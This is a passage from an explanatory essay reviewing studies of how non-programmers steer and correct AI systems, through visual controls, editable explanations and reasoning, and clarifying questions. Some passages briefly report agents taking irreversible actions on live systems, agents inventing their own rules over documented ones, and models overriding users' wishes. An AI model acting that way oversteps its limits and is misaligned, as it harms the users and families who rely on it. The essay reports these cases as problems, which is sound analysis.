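program = (δₙ ∘ … ∘ δ₂ ∘ δ₁) e₀

Here e₀ is the starting program, δ₁ is the first edit and δₙ is the latest. The researchers added a text box and connected it to GPT-5, which turns the user's prompt into a sequence of the same edits that clicks produce, rather than into code. If the user asks to see the Democratic vote share by precinct in political colours, the model might produce four edits that make the layer a choropleth (a map that shades each area according to a value), select the column of data, divide the values into equal intervals and apply a red-and-blue colour scheme.

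Constrained decoding keeps the model within the format by blocking, as the model writes, any piece of output that couldn't lead to a valid edit. The model therefore can't refer to a column that isn't in the data or give a colour code of the wrong length.

Since clicks and prompts produce the same kind of edit, the rest of cartokit handles them the same way. One function applies the edit to the code and another applies it to the map, and a mathematical proof shows that the two stay in agreement. Edits from a prompt also enter the history, so the user can undo them one at a time. The menus and sliders change to show the new settings, so someone who can't read the code can still see what the model did. A chatbot that rewrites the whole program may keep no record of separate changes.

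To see how people would use this, Ziegler and colleagues recruited 18 people who work with map data, two-thirds of them professional data journalists. Half were expert JavaScript programmers and half were near-novices. Each person used three tools, in varying order: cartokit with both controls and prompts, cartokit with controls only, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran GPT-5 and that they instructed in words. With each tool, they had 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post* and then ten minutes to make any map they liked from new data. Simply pasting in the task description was not enough to get the *Post* map from either tool that took prompts. The results for that task were:

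| | Controls and prompts | Controls only | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the map | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 7 min 11 s | 5 min 17 s | Over 30 min |
| Average reported workload (0 to 20) | 4.86 | 4.33 | 10.02 |

When participants could use either prompts or controls, they made only 181 of 2,946 edits (6.14%) with prompts. They wrote 55 prompts across both tasks. The percentage counts a small change of colour the same as a change of map type, so it doesn't measure how much of the finished maps came from prompts. Still, 14 of the 18 participants started with the controls, and some never wrote a prompt during a task. They usually explained that they already knew how to make the change, so describing it felt like an unnecessary step.

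Those who did write prompts mostly had one of these reasons:

- **Repetition.** Setting the boundaries between colours took six to nine separate adjustments. One participant instead asked for steps of ten percentage points outwards from zero. Others finished styling one layer and asked the model to give a second layer the same style.
- **Being stuck.** One participant couldn't find a column in a menu because cartokit had hidden it under the current settings. The model made the three edits needed to use it.
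- **Ambition.** Some asked for analysis that the controls didn't offer, such as combining data from several layers, often without expecting it to work.

The controls also helped people judge and repair what the model had done. One participant asked it to copy a style between layers, saw that the match was incomplete, and fixed the three missing settings by hand. But a valid edit can still be wrong. Another participant asked for a map of the Democratic lead, and the model used the total number of votes instead. The map looked plausible, and the participant didn't notice the error, even though the correct column name was in the prompt.

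Participants had less to work from when they used GitHub Copilot. One had both datasets on the map, but a prompt about size and colour then crashed the program, and a simpler follow-up left a legend with no map. More than half of the participants reached a point where they had no visible output, and the near-novices could do little except report that it didn't work. Of the four near-novices who finished the task with Copilot, three had used cartokit first, and the fourth was a professional cartographer. People who had used cartokit first often wrote prompts that followed the order of its menus and borrowed its terms. This suggests that they learned how to describe a map from the controls, though the numbers are very small.

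It is uncertain how much of this carries over to lay users. Many of the near-novices were new to JavaScript but expert at maps, so they could recognise "choropleth" in a menu. All 18 had used mapping or graphics software that works by direct manipulation, and only 11 had used an AI system for programming. The comparison with Copilot also set a tool made for maps against a general assistant whose code participants had to run in a separate editor. Ziegler and colleagues say they were not trying to find out which way of working is better.

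Models have improved since the sessions began in August 2025. In July 2026, the researchers gave the three map tasks to Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8. It completed two without further help, and the third after two corrections from a researcher who knew the data. The gap in completion rates would therefore probably be much smaller today. The preference for controls might shrink too, since ten participants gave up on cartokit's prompts after early failures. Even with better models, users would still need to see what has changed, since the participant with the wrong column had a working map and no error message.

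### When nobody has built the control

Defenders of plain language can reply that users can ask in words for something no designer foresaw, while visible controls exist only where someone has built them. The study offers some support for this, because when participants asked for analysis that went beyond cartokit's edits, the model could only return a message that it had no suitable edit. Constrained decoding prevents invalid changes, but it also prevents useful changes that the format can't express. Ziegler and colleagues accept that their findings may hold only in fields that already have good direct manipulation tools, such as image processing and 3D modelling. A ready-made visible control is unlikely to exist for the secretary's rule about separated parents and court orders.

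One compromise is to use structured edits where they exist and free code everywhere else. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) does this for AI agents that work on spreadsheets. The agents have special tools for common jobs, such as filling a formula down a column, and can write ordinary code when no tool fits. This covers more requests, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that in tools like theirs, free code can add things to the program that no menu represents, or break what the menus depend on. The controls would then become less and less useful for seeing and correcting what the model has done.

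A model can also build the missing control. Ziegler and colleagues mention DynaVis, a chart-editing system that creates new controls in response to a user's prompts. A similar system could give the secretary a grid with parents down the side, children along the top, and a tick wherever a parent may read a child's notes. This would turn "only their own child's medical notes" into an exact form she could read without knowing any code. She could check it row by row, and she would probably notice the separated father when she reached his name. But the grid would protect the children only if the app took its permissions from it. If the page still downloaded every note and merely hid some, every parent's phone would receive all the notes even if every tick were correct.

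## The view that users should question and correct the system's reasons

A grid of parents and children would show the secretary what the app allows, but not why the system set it up that way. Some researchers think a lay user can steer a system well only if it can explain why it acted and the user can change those reasons, as they could with a colleague.

Suppose the secretary has an AI assistant that sorts parents' emails, and it files a message about a child's inhaler under "Payments". If a new colleague had done this, she would ask why. The colleague might say that the message mentioned the trip fee, and she would answer that anything medical goes to the nurse first. The colleague would then probably file later medical messages correctly too. If she just moved the email to the right folder, the colleague would learn much less, because they wouldn't know whether she had moved it because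 of the sender, the subject or the inhaler.

### A mail sorter that showed its words

The idea grew out of interactive machine learning, in which a user trains a system in quick rounds of giving examples, looking at the result and correcting it. According to *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the term described a person and a program building a decision tree together. Many later systems accepted only examples, so users could tell them that an answer was wrong but not why. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed treating the rules that a system learns from its user as a program that the user may have to debug.

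Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built and tested a system of this kind. EluciDebug looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, here hockey and baseball. It uses naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that counts words. For each folder, it computes a score:

score(folder) = P(folder) × P(word₁ | folder) × P(word₂ | folder) × …

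P(folder) is the share of the already sorted messages that are in that folder. The other terms express how typical each word of the new message is of the folder, and the folder with the higher score wins. Each word's probability comes from a count:

P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (the sum of p + F over all words on the list)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's messages. The other number, p, is an invented count, normally 1, which stops a word that hasn't occurred yet from making the whole product zero.

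Suppose the list has ten words, which together occur 90 times in each folder. "Ice" occurs four times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones. Its probability is then 5/100 for hockey and 1/100 for baseball, so each "ice" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by five.

EluciDebug shows the user these quantities. It displays a word cloud and a chart of how full the folders are beside each message. The cloud contains the words that affected the prediction, with larger type for words that favour one folder more strongly. Another panel has a pair of bars for every word on the list. The user can add or remove words, and can change p by dragging a bar up or down. If the user drags the hockey bar for "ice" until p is 10, the word's probability rises to 14/109, and each occurrence of "ice" multiplies the odds by about 13. The program updates its predictions at once, marks what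 has changed, and lets the user undo any change to the words.

The experiment had 77 participants, none with more than an introductory programming course. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible, starting with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full version of EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages as hockey or baseball. Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a folder contains messages that don't belong there or lacks ones that do.

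| Average per person | Labels only | Words and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score at the end | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score when recalculated with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the sorter works (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who could see and change the words got a better sorter from far fewer labels, and did not report that it was harder work. The third row shows the results recalculated from the labels alone, without participants' changes to the words. In that comparison, the people who had labelled four times as many messages had the better sorter. Correcting reasons is therefore most useful when examples are scarce, as they would be for a secretary with a dozen emails about the trip.

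The full version's users scored 52% higher on the test of understanding, but this result also calls for some caution, because they had a word list like EluciDebug's in front of them while they answered and the other group did not. Neither group did well on questions about folder size, the other half of the formula, although EluciDebug had explained it on screen.

### When the explanation is one more output

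This loop worked because the bars in the explanation displayed the actual numbers in the formula, so a user who moved a bar changed the calculation. Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes partly for this reason. They wanted explanations to be sound (not describing the model as simpler than it is) and complete (leaving out nothing important) without overwhelming the user. They left open whether other kinds of model could meet these demands.

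A large neural network can't meet them in the same way. Its answer comes from billions of weights, and a short list of words and bars can't contain that calculation. Kulesza and colleagues point out that describing the network as if it were a decision tree explains a different model. It also leaves no obvious way to apply a user's correction to the network, since many different networks would fit the same simple tree.

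If the secretary asks a language model why it filed the inhaler message under "Payments", the model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other reply. The explanation "I noticed the trip fee" may be accurate, but it isn't a part of the model that she can adjust.

Dix and colleagues still think that users should give reasons as well as receive them. They distinguish editing a model's rules, when these are readable, from editing an explanation of a more obscure model. For deep networks, one method they suggest is turning a user's reason into extra training examples, but a person using a chatbot cannot do this. They also discuss reasons written in free text, such as a teacher's comment that she chose one of two answers because its vocabulary was better for her pupils. They say the main difficulty is getting such reasons into the system's memory and learning.

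Their paper proposes ideas without testing them in an experiment, but it raises a problem that is easy to miss when a system is compared to a colleague. People's reasons usually apply only to the case at hand. Someone on a hiring panel may prefer one candidate for a PhD and many publications, and another for long experience in industry. Colleagues understand that neither reason is a general rule, but a system that treated the first as one would reject the second candidate.

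### Putting questions to a model

Another approach aims to let people ask for explanations in their own words while keeping the answers tied to how the model works. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) did this in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a patient has diabetes. A user might ask, "What would happen to these predictions if we increased BMI by 10?" A language model translates the question into a short formal query but does not generate the answer. Ordinary software then changes the data, runs the diabetes model again and puts the result into a prepared sentence.

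When a user asks which factors mattered to a prediction, TalkToModel tries several explanation methods and picks the most faithful. It tests each method by slightly changing the factors that the method ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes. The change should be large if the ranking is right.

The study had 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered five questions with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard of charts and menus. The healthcare workers correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. The trained group got 100% and 62.5%. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

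These are large differences, but the questions were about facts that the software could look up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. The study did not test whether people then made better use of the model's predictions. Users also couldn't correct anything, so a doctor who learned that the diabetes model gave too much weight to age could only stop trusting it.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied what people do with such answers. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore the reasons for the advice through a dashboard, a chat with fixed menu choices, a version of this chat that brought up the participant's own reasons, or a free conversation with a GPT-4 agent.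 The agent used the same explanation methods as the other interfaces.

| How the AI explained its advice | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI in the end | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chat | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
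| Menu chat with the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Free conversation | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more, but none produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. People accepted more of the AI's good advice, though this increase was significant only for the menu chat, and they gave up many more of their own right answers. Free conversation, the form closest to talking with a colleague, had the worst result in the last column. It was also the slowest, with sessions averaging 62 minutes, compared with 22 without explanations.

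The paper's tests don't support the claim in its abstract that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Neither self-rated understanding nor trust differed significantly between the dashboard and the menu chats. On an objective measure of understanding, people in free conversation did significantly worse than those given the other explanations. That measure compared the three details a participant relied on most with the three the AI relied on most, so low scores may partly reflect disagreement with the AI rather than confusion about it. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a fluent explanation makes people feel that they understand more than they do. A newer agent might explain better than GPT-4 did, but it would probably also be more fluent, so the illusion could persist.

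### Hippo and the tree of reasons

Participants in those studies could ask about a model but not change it. Researchers have tried to let users make changes too, by allowing them to edit a language model's chain of thought. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this text is long and disorganised and gives users no way to respond. Their prototype, Hippo, turns it into a tree of topics that the user can edit before the final answer appears.

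Hippo takes the reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model that shows its chain of thought in full. A second model, GPT-4o, divides this reasoning into topics and subtopics, which appear on screen one box at a time. If someone asks where to go for the spring holidays, one branch might cover beaches, with boxes below it for famous resorts and quieter places. The user can rewrite a box, have the model write it again, delete it along with everything under it, or add a new one.

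GPT-4o also looks for places where the reasoning depends on something only the user knows. When the chain of thought contains "Wait, what is the user's budget?", Hippo pauses and shows the user the question, which they can answer or skip. Hippo leaves out questions that closely resemble earlier ones because people testing it found the repetition frustrating. When the user has finished, Hippo substitutes the edited reasoning for the model's own, and the model writes its answer from there. Pointing at a sentence in the answer highlights the related boxes.

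Pang and colleagues tested Hippo with 16 people aged 19 to 40, from fields including medicine, finance and film. All used chatbots more than once a week, but 11 of them rarely or never looked at a model's reasoning. Each person took one everyday dilemma to Hippo and another to a comparison system, which showed the reasoning as ordinary text that they could also edit. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but refuse help. The other was whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food and using your things. Participants then rated nine statements from 1 to 7:

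| Statement, in brief | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| The layout made the logic easy to follow | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| I gained useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
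| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| I read the response cautiously | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
| I would use this for important decisions | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two systems were the same, and researchers usually count anything below 0.05 as significant. The first four results are fairly convincing for such a small study. The result for confidence is weak, since one of nine comparisons could easily fall just below 0.05 by chance. The average for caution doesn't show that seven people read Hippo's answer more cautiously and seven less.

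How people used the tree may be more informative than the ratings. They rarely changed a box unless Hippo had asked them something. With the plain text, only four added their own experiences or opinions, and one participant explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." All 16 answered Hippo's questions. One wrote that the friend in the dilemma tended to gaslight people, and was pleased when the answer included advice for that. This suggests that the questions prompted much of what people contributed, and that lay users who receive editable reasons without questions will mostly leave them unchanged.

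But answering a question about a friend's character adds a fact rather than correcting a faulty reason. The participant might have got the same advice by typing the same sentence into an ordinary chat, but the study didn't include one for comparison. The questions could also be unwelcome. In a later session, a neuroscientist asked about memory, and Hippo stopped for help because the reasoning was "a bit fuzzy" on one mechanism, which the neuroscientist didn't want to explain. A film producer in the main study took frequent questions as a sign that the model was not very good.

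Participants thought their edits changed the model's answers in the way they intended, but Pang and colleagues did not test this by comparing answers with and without a given edit. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study couldn't show whether anyone made better decisions. The highlighting links sentences in the answer to boxes in the tree by similar meaning, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge, and does not establish that a box caused a sentence.

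### Feeling in control and catching the mistake

Studies of tasks with right answers are less encouraging. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), 18 people used two tools that listed the AI's assumptions about a data set and let users edit them before or between steps. People felt more in control and found correction easier than with a chatbot, but they did not finish more tasks or work faster. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, 2025) describes a tool like Hippo in which users cut branches off a graph of the reasoning and attach their own, and likewise reports that users found it easier to use and trusted it more.

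Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested user correction with 80 people recruited online. They checked a model's solutions to four school-level maths problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. The design partly resembles Hippo. For one group, the model wrote its solution in separate steps, each with its goal and premises, and users could click on a step to see which earlier ones it relied on. When they reported a mistake in a step, the model kept everything before it and redid the rest. The comparison group saw an ordinary chain of thought and could also correct single steps.

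People rated the structured version as more useful and easier to use, by about 0.4 points out of 7. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% in the comparison group (guessing would have given 50%). Only 13 of the 37 people with the structured version ever recognised a wrong solution, against 24 of 43 in the comparison group. Feedback from those people led to a right answer 36% of the time in the structured group and 60% in the comparison group. The differences in judging and correcting were not statistically significant, so the structure may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefit.

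Correction works much better when somebody knows what is wrong. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let users edit the model's chain of thought like a document with tracked changes. On hard science and maths questions, the model got 54% right at first. One round of ordinary follow-up messages raised this to 65%, and one round of editing to 75%. But most of these "users" were a program that had the worked solution. Zhou and colleagues write that the method suits experts and semi-experts better than general users, and that the model may follow a wrong correction and justify it.

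### What the position assumes

This view assumes that the displayed reasons govern the system's behaviour closely enough that changing them changes the behaviour, which EluciDebug ensured by design. A chain of thought might not meet this condition, either because it omits what drove the answer or because the model doesn't follow the edited version. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that models usually return to their original correct answer after someone alters a step. This is welcome when the alteration is an error, but it shows that an edit need not change the result. Zhou and colleagues saw a model repeat its old mistake after reading the corrected step. To prevent this, their system hides numbers, removes the text after the edit and has another model rewrite what remains. Where a product shows only a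 summary of the reasoning, a user who edited it would be changing the summary, not the text that the model wrote.

A defender can reply that the edit may still work as a new instruction. If the secretary changes "mentions the trip fee, so Payments" to "medical, so the nurse first", the model can follow her sentence whatever led to the first decision. That is probably true, and it would be enough for many purposes. But she could then have given the instruction without asking for a reason, as people who think plain language is enough would have advised. The explanation is worth having only if it helps her find the right correction. If the model had actually chosen "Payments" because this parent's earlier emails were all about money, and she told it to ignore trip fees, the next message about the inhaler could still go there.

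## Can lay users say what they want, and do systems ask?

The secretary could correct her mail assistant with "medical, so the nurse first" because she already knew the rule and thought to state it. The three views differ on how often users can do this. People who think plain language is enough expect a model to fill most of the gaps in a request and ask about the rest. Their critics expect the user and the model to overlook many of the same gaps.

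### What a request leaves out

A request can be underspecified for several reasons. The secretary may think it too obvious to mention that parents will open the sign-up page on their phones. She may forget to mention the court order about one father. She may not have decided whether the volunteers on the trip can read the medical notes. Or she may not know that there is a choice to make. If two parents try to take the last place on the bus at the same moment, the app needs a rule for who gets it, but someone who has only used paper slips has no reason to think of that.

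These gaps have different remedies. A model can often use general knowledge to fill in what the secretary took for granted, but to learn about the court order it has to ask a question that jogs her memory. A question can also prompt her to decide something she hasn't yet decided, though quick results may tempt her to settle too soon. In *Can you feel the vibes?*, Gama, Calegario and colleagues (2025) watched 31 undergraduates vibe code in nine teams at a one-day event and saw teams commit to an idea before exploring others.

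Choices that the user doesn't know about are the hardest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

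Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56 of them, the user's first instruction left out requirements that turned out to be necessary. Users added useful requirements later, and an agent could have worked out about half of these (52%) from the project. The rest presumably had to come from the user. These people were already using coding agents, so lay users may well leave out more.

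### One hundred students and three apps

Some people describe software better than others. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested which skills go with doing it well. They studied 100 students from universities in Zurich and preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand.

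Each student tried out finished sample apps and then directed a model, Claude Sonnet 4, to copy them or add features. The students typed into a chat box next to a live preview and never saw any code. One app planned meals and another dealt with courses and exams. The third was a toy with meaningless labels, so that the model couldn't infer what the app should do from a word like "planner". One researcher then scored each feature without knowing whose app it was.

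The students also took three tests. They explained a technical concept from their studies to a non-expert in 300 to 450 words, answered 12 programming questions that didn't depend on any particular language, and did a short test of general reasoning. Later, an expert graded the quality of their prompts.

| Measure | Correlation with app score | Correlation after allowing for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
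| Computer science achievement | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Writing skill | 0.29 | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| General reasoning | 0.35 | – |
| Quality of the prompts | 0.48 | – |

A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, about 15% for computer science and 8% for writing. Together, the two skills account for 21%. So both help predict who will do well, but most of the differences between students came from other sources, including chance and imperfect tests.

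Surprisingly, computer science mattered even though nobody could see the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that courses may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them useful vocabulary, but they can't establish cause from a study of this kind. Better writers wrote better prompts, and prompt quality accounted for about half of the link between writing and app scores. That link may be stronger than it looks, because the two essay graders agreed slightly less than planned, and a noisy measure tends to weaken a correlation. Practice with chatbots didn't seem to help, as students who used language models more often did somewhat worse (a correlation of –0.26).

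None of the participants was a lay user. All had completed an introductory computer science course, had used language models for programming, and had advanced English. The correlation might be larger in the general population, where people's knowledge of computing varies much more, but we can't determine that from this study.

The students could also see what they were supposed to build, which the secretary can't. Some students in the pilot study had overlooked features of the sample apps, so the researchers added a banner that pointed out features they hadn't tried. The participants therefore had little to decide and few hidden choices to discover. They only had to describe a visible app within a time limit, yet their average score was 0.45 out of 1.

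### Missing facts and missing vocabulary

Earlier research on beginners, however, suggests that lay users may not need to learn technical terms. According to Thorgeirsson and colleagues, *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the information in a novice's prompt predicted success better than its technical vocabulary. Replacing vague terms with precise ones made little difference. A wrong word mattered when it changed the meaning, as when a student wrote "print" (show something on the screen) instead of "return" (hand a result back to the rest of the program). Students who were stuck often reworded their prompts without adding information, which rarely helped.

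By this account, the secretary would gain little from changing "may see only their own child's medical notes" to "implement role-based access control", and more from adding that some parents are separated and that a court has barred one of them. Examples may help too. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people explained to a model and to another person how to transform data. Those with programming experience did modestly better, but the style of the description, such as using many examples, mattered more. The Bucharest teacher's specification for her school-trips app was also full of examples.

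*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), an early study of how people without expertise in AI write prompts, found that they experimented unsystematically and carried over misleading expectations from conversations with people. Models have improved greatly since then and handle clumsy wording better, but they are no better at handling missing facts that only the user knows.

### How often models ask

An assistant could make up for a vague request by asking what the user means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether ten models did this, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when given only the question, the models nearly always answered it without asking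 for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but only for about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and the requests for clarification even rarer.

Su and Cardie think the cause may be training that rewards answers people rate as helpful, which does little to encourage a model to express uncertainty. The models also weren't especially good at identifying ambiguity, because they labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. All ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and a wrong guess about a film does very little harm.

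Some newer models ask more when they work as agents. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks at a simulated company. The instructions lacked necessary information, and the agents had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through its actions and Claude's halfway through, by which time an agent may have done a good deal of work based on a wrong guess.

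People don't ask about every ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models and found that people rarely questioned an ambiguous phrase directly. Speakers often leave a phrase vague to save time, and spelling it out wouldn't have helped with the task. Models sometimes did ask, for example by offering two possible meanings of "the previous one". Still, some ambiguities that nobody cleared up caused confusion later. An assistant therefore has to judge which ambiguities matter enough to ask about.

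Coding agents seem weakest on the gaps that a lay user is least likely to notice. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what three agents established before writing code with a checked list of the information they needed. All three did best on the purpose and scope of the request, and worse on how the code was organised and what the data meant. OpenAI's Codex covered only 41.9% of the points about what the data meant. In the trip app, one such point is whether "parent" in the school's records means a legal guardian or anyone the school may phone in an emergency.

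### What answers can fix

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model gains from asking questions. Its 100 tasks were based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a client, played by another language model with the complete requirements. The agent then built the software without further help. It passed a task only if the software passed every test.

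Li and colleagues also ran two of the models without any questions, and with the full requirements from the start:

| Model | No questions | After questioning the client | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions recovered more than half of what the models had lost because the request was incomplete. Of the nine models that asked, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Some failures came from misunderstanding the answers. Depending on the model, agents later misstated 2.8 to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

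The experiment shows that questions are useful, but it doesn't show that the models would have asked them unprompted, because their instructions told them to clarify what was missing. The client was also unusually good. It had every requirement, it corrected the agent's misinterpretations, and a third model checked its replies before the agent received them. The secretary might instead answer "I'm not sure", or agree to something she doesn't understand.

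Liu and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know some of the requirements. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 software and research tasks like the one about the online shop. Each task has five requirements. The first instruction covers at most two, and the project contains enough evidence to work out the rest. The agent can read files, run experiments and question a simulated user.

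When eight leading models received the full requirements, they completed 61% to 83% of the tasks. With the partial instruction, their first-attempt success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64% to 11%, and MiMo-v2.6-Pro did best, at 28%. Asking the simulated user questions could help little, because it didn't have the missing requirements.

When models were prompted to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed instead of a complete order, the share of requirements they met on the first attempt rose by 16 to 34 percentage points. They still met far fewer than when they were given the full requirements. Liu and colleagues also reviewed 100 failed attempts, including some by weaker models. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled the evidence. In 25, it invented its own rule where the project already documented one, and in 10 it acted on the owner's mistaken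 belief even though the records contradicted it.

A real user may be able to help more than the simulated ones. The secretary might never think to mention separated parents, but she could easily answer the question "Are there any parents who must not see their child's records?" She would learn from the question that she has a choice and could then make it, but only if the model came up with the question.

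### When a question is worth a minute

Questions also have a cost, as the film producer who tired of Hippo's interruptions found. A simple rule is that the system should ask when

*p* × *C* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it has misread the request, *C* is the cost of a wrong result, and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system has misunderstood the secretary. A wrong version would cost her 60 minutes, and answering a question takes her one minute. If the system goes ahead without asking, she loses 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average, so it should ask. With these costs, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 1 in 60, or about 1.7%.

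This assumes her answer settles the matter. If she can answer usefully only half the time, the question still saves her six minutes on average, well over the one minute it takes. The rule also assumes the system asks before it starts. If it asks halfway through, some of the work may already be wasted.

The bigger difficulty is that the system has to estimate *p*. Suppose the true chance of a misreading is 20% but the model estimates 1%. It calculates an expected loss of 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes to ask, so it goes ahead without asking. The secretary saves a minute but loses 12 on average. The opposite mistake wastes less time in this example. If the true chance is 1% and the model estimates 20%, she spends one minute to save an average of 0.6. But 30 such questions would take half an hour and save her only 18 minutes, and she might begin to click "yes"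 without reading them.

A model's estimate can be far too low because the model has missed a possible meaning. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the interpretations a request allows from those a particular model can come up with, and argues that the model can act only on the second group. If a model interprets "parents" only as couples who share a login, it will find nothing ambiguous in the secretary's request, and *p* will be close to zero. Raising the stakes won't help much then, because even very high stakes multiplied by almost zero give a small number. Telling the model that medical notes are sensitive might lead it to require stronger passwords but still not ask about separated parents.

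The harm from a mistake can also be hard to measure in minutes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists Replit, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Cursor among the products whose agents have taken irreversible actions on live systems. A leak from the trip app would mainly harm the families, so a system that counted only the secretary's time would ask too rarely.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

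Companies that train models also give them guidance on interpreting requests. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

The October 2026 version gives more guidance on requests that don't cover a situation. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need good judgment in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". In the document itself, which thezvi quotes at length, OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really'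 wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings, much as the secretary's spreadsheet could show both averages. If the user might regret the request on reflection, the model should check with them.

In one of the new examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should find a restaurant, say what it noticed, and ask whether to add a note about the allergy before it places the order. OpenAI considers it a mistake to order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note without asking. By the rule above, this is an easy case, since a question takes seconds and a wrong dish could be dangerous. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers this clear, so they teach a model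 little about difficult cases.

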